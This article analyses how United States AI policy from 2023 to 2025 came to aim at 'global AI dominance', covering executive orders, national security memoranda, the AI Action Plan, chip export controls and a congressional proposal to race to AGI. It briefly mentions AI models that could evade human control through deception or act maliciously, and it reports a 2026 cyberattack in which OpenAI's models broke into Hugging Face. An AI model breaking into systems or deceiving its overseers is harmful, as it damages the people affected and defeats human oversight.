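# "AI Dominance" as the Goal of United States Federal Policy, 2023 to 2025

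## The policy instruments and two ways to define success

Successive United States governments have held that the country should lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2023 and 2025, presidents, their advisers and a commission that advises Congress came to describe AI as a race that the United States must win against rivals, chiefly China. On January 23, 2025, three days into his second term, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* include the text of this order and later orders on AI.

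This dominance framing has since accompanied decisions about which chips American companies may sell abroad, whether states may regulate AI, what the government's AI testing office is for, and which international agreements the country joins. In each case, the framing may have motivated officials, or they may have used it to justify something they would have done anyway. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of the documents, because the same sentence can have very different consequences in an executive order than in a commission's report.

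### What each instrument can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal officials. The Constitution does not mention such orders. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for members of Congress, that an order has legal force only if the president draws on powers that Article II of the Constitution gives the office or that Congress has delegated. Such an order binds federal agencies, but it cannot appropriate money or repeal a statute. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws illustrates these limits, because it cancels none of those laws. It instructs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, tells the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, and asks two presidential advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

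An order stays in force after its author leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president or Congress revokes it. The next president is usually the one who ends it. Richards traced a minor rule requiring federal contractors to post a notice on union membership through four administrations: George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. AI orders have also been short-lived. President Joe Biden's main order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI lasted from October 2023 until Trump's first day back in office. Biden's order on AI infrastructure, from January 14, 2025, lasted until July, when Trump replaced it with an order on speeding up data centers.

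Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it, so Executive Order 14179 also directed officials to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's safety order and, "consistent with applicable law", to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy.

Congress can pass a bill to nullify an order that rests on delegated power, or refuse to fund it. But a president who supports the order can veto the bill, and Richards cited a study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. Courts can act faster. By January 29, 2025, a federal judge had temporarily blocked Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, as Bomboy noted in *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* (2025).

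A national security memorandum serves much the same purpose for defense, intelligence and foreign policy. Administrations keep renaming the series, so Biden's are National Security Memoranda (NSMs) and Trump's are National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs), but the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) cautions against reading much legal significance into the labels. The practical difference is that these memoranda are often secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Security and LGBTQI+ Rights*, a collection of posts on presidential directives, reports that about half of such documents are classified and that around a third of those from Trump's first term were still publicly unidentified when it ended.

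Biden's memorandum on AI, NSM-25 of October 2024, formally remained in force for more than sixteen months after he left office, until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it in June 2026. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows, which gives the government leverage over any developer that sells to the military. It also promises a classified annex, so outsiders can read only part of the policy. Funding still depends on Congress. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read NSPM-11 and an executive order of the same week as a turn by Trump toward a more cautious stance on advanced AI.

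An action plan is weaker than either. It lists what agencies should do next, and officials usually write one because an order requires it. Executive Order 14179 gave Trump's advisers 180 days to produce a plan for achieving dominance, and the result, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", appeared on July 23, 2025. Such a plan creates no legal duties for companies and no budget for agencies. Its items take effect when somebody turns them into an order, a regulation, a contract or a statute. Trump did this for some items the same day by signing executive orders on data centers and AI exports. A later administration can abandon the rest by not acting on them, without revoking anything.

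Congress sets up commissions to study a problem, hold hearings and report back. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts more than 170 of them since 1989. They can bring in expertise that Congress lacks and make a proposal more acceptable to both parties, but critics say decisionmakers mostly ignore their recommendations. Because a commission cannot carry out its own recommendations, nobody has to repeal them, and any influence they have appears in documents that others write. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021, was one of these commissions.

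Export controls bind private companies most directly. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a product or technology may go to certain countries or buyers, and breaking it can be a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes how the system works. In 2018 Congress gave the president broad authority, with no expiry date, to control exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. If they disagree with Commerce, the dispute moves up through three interagency committees, with a final appeal to the president, who has no deadline for deciding. An item on no control list may still need a licence if the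 buyer is a foreign military.

Export controls have two limits that matter for chips. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Congress has regulated exports through bans and quantity limits rather than duties. A control also cannot stop a buyer from getting something comparable elsewhere. Since 1969 Congress has required officials to consider this "foreign availability", because a control on goods that others sell freely loses American firms business without denying the target anything. A control is easier to undo than to make effective, since Commerce can rewrite the rule or grant licences under the existing one.

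### Being ahead and being better off

Officials who use these instruments need a criterion for success, which can be relative or absolute. Under a relative-advantage criterion, success is measured by how far a country is ahead of a rival. If the best American AI model is a year ahead of the best Chinese one, that counts as success, whatever effects the two models have on people. An absolute-outcome criterion measures success by people's safety, prosperity and rights, regardless of which country is ahead. Fewer deaths from missed diagnoses because hospitals use AI would count as success, even if the hospitals use a Chinese model.

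The two criteria can move in opposite directions. If the American lead shrank from twelve months to six in a year when AI-assisted fraud fell by half, the year would have gone badly by the first criterion and well by the second. National security falls partly under both, because people care about it for its own sake, but it also depends partly on how a country's abilities compare with those of a possible attacker.

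Official documents tend to combine the two definitions of success. Executive Order 14179 sets dominance as the policy "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Read literally, this makes the lead a means to those outcomes. That position is coherent if the lead does produce them, but the order contains no measure of human flourishing, so nobody could use it to identify a year in which the lead grew and people were worse off.

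Purer examples of the absolute-outcome criterion come from statements on AI safety. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by American and Chinese officials and scientists. One is the Bletchley Declaration, signed in 2023 by the United States, China and 27 other countries, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". On this view, losing control of an AI system would be a failure for both countries, whichever had built it. The collection shows that prominent people in both countries used such language, but not how common it was, because Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

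The words for the relative goal also differ in strength. Leadership means being first, and a country loses it when a rival overtakes it. Preeminence means being first by a clear margin, and a country loses it when a rival draws close. Dominance means being beyond challenge, and a country loses it as soon as a rival can compete seriously. A country can keep its lead by advancing faster than its rivals, which may also do well. To be dominant, it would probably also have to hold rivals back or make other countries dependent on its technology. Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports takes the latter approach. It promotes the sale abroad of the whole American "AI stack" (chips, data centers, models and applications) and gives "continued technological dominance" as one of its purposes.

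Executive Order 14179 uses "American Leadership" in its title and "global leader" in its first section, and "dominance" first appears in its second. The export order switches between "leadership" and "dominance" from one section to the next. The drafters may have treated the two words as synonyms, so the choice of word in any one passage should not be given too much weight. The distinction is still useful for asking what a policy would have to achieve to count as a success.

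### Before 2023

Trump had also set a goal for American AI in his first term. On February 11, 2019, he signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), an order that launched the "American AI Initiative". It made it government policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position" in AI research and deployment. The 2025 order kept the phrase "sustain and enhance" but replaced "leadership position" with "dominance".

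The earlier order includes more about the public. One of its five principles is to foster trust in AI and protect civil liberties and privacy, and it lists working with foreign partners and allies among the requirements for leadership. It called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, to produce a plan on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems. The order could only encourage spending. It told research agencies to budget whatever amount was "appropriate" for a priority but set no figure.

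The order also warns repeatedly of "strategic competitors" and adversarial nations that might acquire American technology, and it calls for a separate action plan, possibly classified, to protect the American advantage against them. It does not name China, whose 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But the Congressional Research Service found that the administration had used export controls primarily to counter China, with restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei and measures against Chinese efforts to turn civilian technology to military use.

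Biden went further in that direction. In October 2022 his Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The next month OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try. Its release brought frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, into public debate, and within a year Biden had signed his safety order. Much of the policy later described as pursuing AI dominance was therefore in place before the term was adopted.

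### How to tell whether a slogan shaped a policy

When a policy follows a slogan, how can anyone tell whether the slogan shaped it? Three tests help, though none of them is conclusive.

Timing is the simplest test of whether a slogan influenced a policy, because a slogan cannot have caused a policy that came before it. The October 2022 chip controls preceded Executive Order 14179 by more than two years, so the goal of "global AI dominance" did not produce them, although an older wish to stay ahead of China may well have. Timing is better at ruling out influence than at establishing it. The slogan arrived in January 2025 along with a new president and new appointees who had their own views on regulation, so a policy that appeared that spring could be entirely due to them.

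Another test is whether officials gave the race as their reason, preferably at the time and in the document that made the decision. Trump's order against state AI laws easily passes this test, because it states that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". But the same passage also contains objections to 50 different rulebooks, to ideological bias in AI models and to states that regulate beyond their borders, and any of these might have been reason enough for the order without the race. Reasons given after the decision deserve even less weight. Richards described a case over Trump's first-term order on "sanctuary" cities, in which the Attorney General issued a memorandum that interpreted the order more narrowly. A federal appeals court declined to defer to the memorandum, partly because it seemed to be a response to the lawsuit.

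The remaining test is whether the same framing also supported the opposite policy. If some officials cite the race with China as a reason to refuse it advanced chips, and others (or the same ones, later) cite it as a reason to sell them, then the race doesn't explain the choice and something else must. The framing could still have mattered by ruling out other options. Officials can present either refusing or selling chips as a way to win, but an agreement with China that both countries slow down is much harder to defend in those terms. The proposals that officials never seriously considered are therefore evidence as well.

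## How presidential orders and plans defined success

Four main documents set out the aims of American AI policy between October 2023 and July 2025. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety and, a year later, a national security memorandum. Trump signed an order that made AI dominance federal policy, and his advisers followed it with the Action Plan. All four documents call for American leadership, but they differ on why the country should lead and on whether anything else counts as success.

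### Biden's 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It begins with AI's potential for "both promise and peril", then sets out eight principles to guide agencies, starting with AI that is "safe and secure". The rest cover responsible innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and America's role abroad.

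Most of these principles describe absolute outcomes. Biden wanted less fraud and discrimination, workers who share in the gains, and tests that find dangerous behavior before a system goes into use. The order also defines the kind of model that most worried his officials, a "dual-use foundation model", as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), can do many kinds of task, and could seriously endanger security or public health. Such a model might help non-experts make biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception, all of which would harm people whichever country was ahead.

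Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treats leadership mainly as a means. Biden wrote that the speed of AI's progress "compels the United States to lead" for the sake of its security, economy and society. Under the eighth principle, this leadership is "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and also includes inventing safeguards and promoting them abroad. The order's statement of policy names no rival and mentions competitor countries only as governments with which the United States should promote safety principles. It applies the word "dominant" to large firms that might use their control of chips, computing power or data against smaller ones.

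The order's principles have no targets, so an official could have listed what the government had done under each, but could not have shown from the order alone that AI had become safer.

### The 2024 memorandum's two measures

A year later, Biden put more weight on competition in a memorandum to national security agencies, which his earlier order had called for. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, warns that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it uses AI with "responsible speed". It says these competitors are "working hard to catch up" and may soon devote resources to research that American developers cannot match without government support. The public text does not name China, the obvious candidate. A classified annex covers adversaries' use of AI.

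Under the memorandum's three objectives, the United States is to lead the development of safe and trustworthy AI, use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and build a framework for international governance. The passage on governance gives two measures of success. One is the "preeminence" of American technology and innovation. The other is American leadership in developing "effective global norms", together with American engagement in institutions that rest on international law and human rights.

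The memorandum sets a double criterion of preeminence and leadership on norms. The second part is not quite an absolute-outcome criterion, because the United States could lead on norms that made nobody safer. But leading on norms does not require a rival to fail. Norms need other governments to accept them, so China's agreement to a rule on military AI would count in America's favor. The two measures can also conflict, since a strong norm might require American companies to delay a powerful model. The memorandum has no rule for deciding which measure should then take priority.

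Biden gave officials work to do on both preeminence and norms. For preeminence, his chief economic adviser had 180 days to assess the competitive advantage of American AI companies, looking at chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and electricity. That assessment would have been the closest thing to a measure of American preeminence. Biden also made it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreigners work in the United States, and he told officials to speed up permits for data centers and the power lines they need. The Defense Department was to study which allies could develop and share AI systems with the United States. For norms, the State Department had 120 days to write a strategy that covered relations with allies and included guidance on engaging with competitors.

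Safety also has two roles in NSM-25, to protect against harm and to help preserve the US lead in AI. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Commerce Department, was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. Biden presented this testing as essential to "preserving United States AI leadership", because tests and standards help a technology spread around the world.

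Biden had less than three months left in office. Every task with a deadline of 90 days or more, including the strategy on norms and the tests of two models, fell due after Trump's inauguration, so the double criterion was largely an instruction to the next administration.

Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, but its status was already uncertain. Biden wrote it to fulfil a section of his 2023 order, so it seems to fall within the review of everything done under that order that Trump ordered in January 2025, though Trump's order does not mention it. It also borrowed definitions from the 2023 order, which Trump had revoked, and modeled its rules for agencies on a budget office memorandum that Trump wanted revised within 60 days. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far agencies still followed it in 2025, because the progress reports it required went to the president.

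### Dominance becomes the policy

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, a two-page replacement for Biden's safety order. The Federal Register published it as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump had revoked Biden's order three days earlier in a separate order, where it was item "(ggg)" in the list of revocations, according to the notes to the U.S. Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The new order therefore had only to set a different goal and undo what agencies had done under Biden's order.

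The order's stated policy is to sustain and enhance AI dominance as a means to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. But a country is competitive only in comparison with others, and its security depends partly on how it compares with them. Human flourishing is the only one of the three that Americans could clearly achieve regardless of what happened abroad.

The order does not mention China or any other competitor or ally. It uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order. Its only requirement for AI systems themselves is that they be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It describes Biden's policies as barriers to innovation but does not identify any rule that had held a company back.

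Dominance had one immediate use as a standard, in the review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. Officials had to look even for actions that might conflict with the new policy, so any rule that slowed a company down was suspect, whatever its public benefit. The test was so loose that its effect depended on the officials who applied it. An administration that disliked Biden's rules could have written much the same instruction with "innovation" or "growth" in place of "dominance".

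### The Action Plan and the largest ecosystem

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) turned the sentence into a program. Trump's advisers on science (Michael Kratsios), AI and cryptocurrency (David Sacks), and national security (Marco Rubio) signed its introduction. Its 30 topics fall under three "pillars", with 15 on innovation, eight on infrastructure and seven on diplomacy and security. Most topics have a paragraph or two of argument followed by recommended actions, usually with a lead agency for each.

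The plan's introduction says the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance", but a few lines later it describes Trump's January order as a call to "retain" dominance. The difference matters because it determines whether the country needs to protect its position or find out how much further it has to go, and the plan gives no baseline for either. The plan puts the United States ahead in building data centers, in the performance of computing hardware and in models, so dominance presumably means more than leading in these areas. In a quotation at the front, Trump calls for dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged".

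The plan's main reason for racing, given in its introduction, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. A shorter version on the White House's AI website, *AI Action Plan*, lists "security" benefits instead of military ones. Neither version defines "ecosystem" or gives evidence for the claim.

An ecosystem could be measured by its computing power, developers, revenue or the number of people who use its models, and different countries might lead on different measures. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the plan's text in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One of them, Caleb Withers, wrote that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, already led American ones in both capability and use when the plan came out.

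Size may well help a country set standards. Developers who have learned one company's tools keep building with them, new customers choose what the developers know, and the company's formats become the default. America's AI Action Plan comes closest to this argument in its discussion of open models, but it says only that such models "could become global standards in some areas" of business and research, which is much more cautious than its introduction.

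Formal standards are negotiated in organizations such as the International Telecommunication Union. The plan criticizes Chinese companies for influencing this work by trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. If the largest ecosystem set the standards automatically, a country that already led in hardware and models would have little reason to object. The example could still fit the claim if China has the larger facial recognition industry, but AI would then consist of many ecosystems, each with its own leader, and no single race would decide who sets the standards.

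The economic benefits also depend on how widely AI is used, which a large industry doesn't guarantee. The Action Plan identifies "limited and slow adoption" as the bottleneck, especially in large organizations and in sectors such as healthcare, where distrust and complicated rules hold it back. A hospital that doesn't use AI gains little from the size of the American AI industry. A country with hardly any AI companies could still benefit a great deal by using foreign models well.

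The introduction also compares the contest to the space race, which had a recognizable end when American astronauts walked on the Moon. A contest to have the largest AI ecosystem has no such end point, because the country that leads one year would have to lead again the next.

### Several finish lines

The rest of the plan, which AGORA's database of AI policies reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), defines success in several other ways. The United States must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and lead in applying them, with a "try-first" culture across American industry. It should sell its whole AI stack to every country willing to join its alliance, so that allies do not come to depend on rivals. Its diplomats should press for American values in standards bodies, and its armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their "global military preeminence". The country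 should also build the world's largest and best collection of scientific data and lead in open models.

Some of these goals compete with each other, most clearly building better models and expanding the use of existing ones. *America's AI Action Plan* includes both without ranking them, but the White House's web summary of the plan favors use, stating that "it is the uses of technology" that create growth and jobs. If that is right, and slow adoption is the main obstacle, helping hospitals and factories use today's models may do more for Americans than widening the lead over China.

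The goal of spreading American technology also conflicts with the goal of keeping it from adversaries. Open models spread it because anyone can download them, including Chinese companies and the Chinese military. The more widely American companies sell chips, the harder it becomes to keep adversaries from getting them. The plan also calls for rapid military adoption of AI, yet it describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood", which makes them hard to rely on where lives are at stake.

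Pursuing dominance can also make it harder to build an alliance. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology program at CNAS, supported extending the American advantage but saw a tension between calling for "dominance" in public and asking allies to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies and feared that Washington would use that dependence as it had used its power over trade. The plan gives them some reason for this fear, and may lead allies to want a second supplier, because it recommends using American export rules and "secondary tariffs" to pressure allies that sell adversaries what the United States refuses to sell.

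The plan includes ways to measure progress both against other countries and in absolute terms, but it defines no result as victory or defeat. Defense and intelligence officials would keep comparing how far American, competitor and adversary security agencies had adopted AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called AISI until June) would assess American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. Chilukuri welcomed such comparisons because intelligence agencies usually look abroad and the Commerce Department at home, and the two rarely combine what they know. For the absolute measures, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would test how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks, and the Labor Department would study its effects on jobs.

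The Action Plan presents AI as a race but seldom mentions China, which is absent from the introduction and comes up in only three passages of the body. In one, the plan calls for CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Another contrasts stagnant American energy capacity with China's rapidly growing grid, and says that the path to AI dominance "depends on changing this troubling trend". The third, on international organizations, mentions Chinese influence in its heading. The passages on chip controls refer to "foreign adversaries" and "countries of concern" instead.

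Commentators took the rival to be China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarized the plan as a bid for supremacy "in the race with China". The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, titled its analysis *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

### What the plan kept on risk

The Action Plan contains more about risk than the January order would suggest. It proposes a research program on AI interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. It calls for CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for dangers involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also recommends creating a center where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about AI security threats, and preparing plans for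 responding when AI systems fail.

The plan's firmest measure would require research institutions that receive federal money to buy custom-made genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. The plan calls for the government to enforce this requirement instead of relying on institutions to vouch for themselves. The measure addresses the risk that AI may make it easier for someone to design a dangerous pathogen and order its genetic material from a commercial supplier.

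The plan often justifies this work on national security grounds. It argues that understanding AI systems better would let the United States use them more fully in defense, and that testing American models matters partly because their risks are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess. This justification may have protected such research in an administration that rejected Biden's approach to safety, but it offers less support for work on dangers that have little to do with a rival. Biden's order listed the evasion of human control among the risks of powerful models, whereas the plan funds research on control without describing that danger.

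The plan gives less attention to some other harms. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case they "unduly burden AI innovation". On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on another issue in the plan, ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. The plan still addresses some harms outside national security, including through retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI and help for courts that face fake evidence.

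### How much changed between Biden and Trump

The four documents compare as follows.

| Document | Goal | Rival | Measure of success | Place of safety | Role of allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Develop and govern AI safely and responsibly | None in its statement of policy | Eight principles without targets; leadership includes safeguards | First principle | Partners in managing risk |
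| NSM-25 (October 2024) | Lead in safe AI and use it for national security | Unnamed "strategic competitors" | Technological preeminence and leadership on global norms | An aim in itself and a support for leadership | Partners in developing AI and setting norms |
| Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) | "Sustain and enhance" global AI dominance | None | Dominance, undefined | Absent, apart from national security | None |
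| Action Plan (July 2025) | Win a race for global dominance | Mostly "adversaries" and "rivals"; China in three passages | Largest ecosystem, and several other finish lines | Research and testing, largely for national security | Customers for American technology and partners in export controls |

There is a good case that Trump's AI policy continued Biden's. Before Trump returned to office, NSM-25 called for the world's most advanced computing facilities, faster permits, wider military use of AI and better protection against theft. Biden's officials planned to test models for many of the same dangers that CAISI would later look for. They also believed that losing the technological lead would damage safety and human rights around the world. Trump's order also treats the lead as a means to something better. Biden's policies came before the slogan of dominance, so the slogan cannot have been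 their source.

Some of those who see a break between Biden's and Trump's policies welcomed it. The R Street Institute praised Trump for moving away from the "fear-based, over-regulatory vision" of Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a set of principles for protecting the public. The Action Plan called Biden's actions "dangerous". It has no section on equity and civil rights, which had their own principle in Biden's 2023 order. It also does not address skilled immigration, which Biden had treated as a national security priority. Biden had hoped to agree on norms in international bodies, while the plan treats them as places to "counter authoritarian influence".

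Trade in AI technology falls between the two. Janet Egan of CNAS called Trump's active promotion of American technology overseas a "markedly different approach" from Biden's heavy reliance on restricting chip exports. She describes the emphasis fairly, but the plan also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines.

The two administrations agreed on much of what the country should do to get ahead but differed more on what should count as success. The most important change was that the 2025 documents dropped the second measure in the 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, which was American leadership on norms. An official could have used that measure to defend an international rule that slowed American companies. Under the 2025 documents, the official would have to show that the rule helped the country win.

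The practical effect of that loss is harder to establish. Biden's second measure had barely begun to operate when he left office, so there is little record of how agencies would have used it. Trump's advisers may also have dropped it because they disliked regulation and international bodies, rather than because of China.

### Trump on AI risk in autumn 2026

A year later, Trump cited the race in answering the heads of AI companies. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed. He wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

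Trump replied on September 14 with a series of posts, which Josh Boak of the Associated Press described in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also alleged a conspiracy to hold the technology back, which he said pleased only China. His argument relied almost purely on the relative-advantage criterion. He treated a slower pace as a benefit to China, and so did not need to discuss whether it would make Americans safer. He had signed an order on AI innovation and security only that June, after more than sixteen months in office.

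His position softened within weeks. On September 29 he announced that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. The headline of Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) places the responsibility with the companies. Companies that had asked for government oversight instead agreed to oversee themselves, although the external reviews went further than anything in his posts two weeks before.

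On October 4 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", as ABC News quoted him in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, and Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help to run it. The choice of an intelligence chief and a consumer protection official suggests that Trump had more in mind than the pace of development. So does the plan to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, which the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as Pareesa Afreen noted in The News International's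 *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and he set out no specific actions or oversight.

By early November, Trump was willing to consider rules. An interviewer on the CBS program *60 Minutes* asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He answered that the risks were manageable and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not leave the country a distant second to China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*).

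Trump cited the race with China in September to reject guardrails and in November to limit how far they could go. Competition with China therefore cannot by itself explain why he changed his position. Public opinion may have played a part, as Boak had described AI as a growing political liability. Many rules could meet the November condition, because they could slow American companies slightly without putting them far behind. *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), a summary of the interview by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, said it was still unclear how far any safeguards would go.

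## The congressional commissions and the call for a race to AGI

None of the four presidential documents made it a national goal to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all mental tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, had proposed this goal in November 2024, a month after Biden signed his memorandum. The commission wanted the government to race to AGI as it had once raced to build the atomic bomb. Another commission had already described AI to Congress as a contest with China, but not as a race to AGI.

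### The 2021 commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as its chair. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that Congress had given it the mission of maintaining the American advantage in AI. Congress had therefore made the country's position relative to others part of the commission's assignment. Bajraktari also reported that the people the commission consulted widely agreed that democratic principles should guide AI.

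In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They urged Congress to double spending on non-defense AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's.

This contest was largely about putting AI to use. LexLeader's *Who Has AI Advantage in US vs. China?* reports that the commission's vice chair thought the United States lacked the strategy, organization and resources to beat China at using AI effectively. The commissioners also wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia.

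### Who sits on the USCC

Congress created the USCC in October 2000, around the time it debated normal trade relations with China. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress wanted to keep watch on both China and the executive branch. The Republican and Democratic leaders in each chamber each choose three of the 12 members. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, chose Kuiken, his former national security adviser. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, chose Leland Miller, who runs a company that studies the Chinese economy.

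The commissioners usually hold six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and publish a report of about 800 pages. Including both parties does not guarantee a range of views on China. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong of Reuters described the commission as known for hawkish proposals. Its legal mandate is to study the security implications of trade with China, so its members have little occasion to ask what Americans might gain from AI regardless of what China does.

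Congress sometimes acts on the USCC's recommendations. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) notes that a 2018 law on foreign investment adopted many of the commission's 2017 proposals. Kuiken also credited the commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies. Both accounts come from the commission itself, and members of Congress often have similar ideas on their own. In 2024, for instance, the commission's second recommendation was to end duty-free entry for online purchases under $800. Congress voted to repeal that exemption in 2025, but many others had also called for its repeal.

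### The 2024 proposal

The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on November 19, 2024, was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

The commissioners proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and that it fund those contracts. Agencies usually depend on annual budgets, but a company is more willing to build a data center if it knows the government will still be paying for it in five years.

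The other step was for the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A company that receives a rated order must generally accept it and fill it before its ordinary commercial orders. Most rated orders are marked DO, and DX orders go ahead of them. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few top-priority programs, such as nuclear missile submarines. In a chip shortage, a factory would fill a DX order for the AGI project before a DO order for army radios, and both before a carmaker's order.

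One DX order does not outrank another, so the rating loses value as more programs receive it. The commissioners did not list the items they meant, but an AI "ecosystem" could include chips, cooling equipment and the transformers that connect data centers to the grid. Hospitals and electricity companies also need such equipment.

They also proposed no budget, and Tong noted that they gave no specific investment strategies. They included no measures for testing an AGI system or keeping it under control. In the same list, they asked for an investigation into the safety testing of consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

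All 12 members voted for the report. They voted on its 32 recommendations together, so the vote does not show how strongly each member felt about the AGI recommendation, although they agreed that it was one of the ten most important. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that he had worked on the proposal with fellow commissioners Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the military. He later joined Trump's State Department as an under secretary, so the proposal's supporters had ways to influence the government besides the report.

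### The evidence that China was racing

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed this in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete, on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. None offered evidence that China was doing so. China's 2017 AI plan looked to him like ordinary industrial policy.

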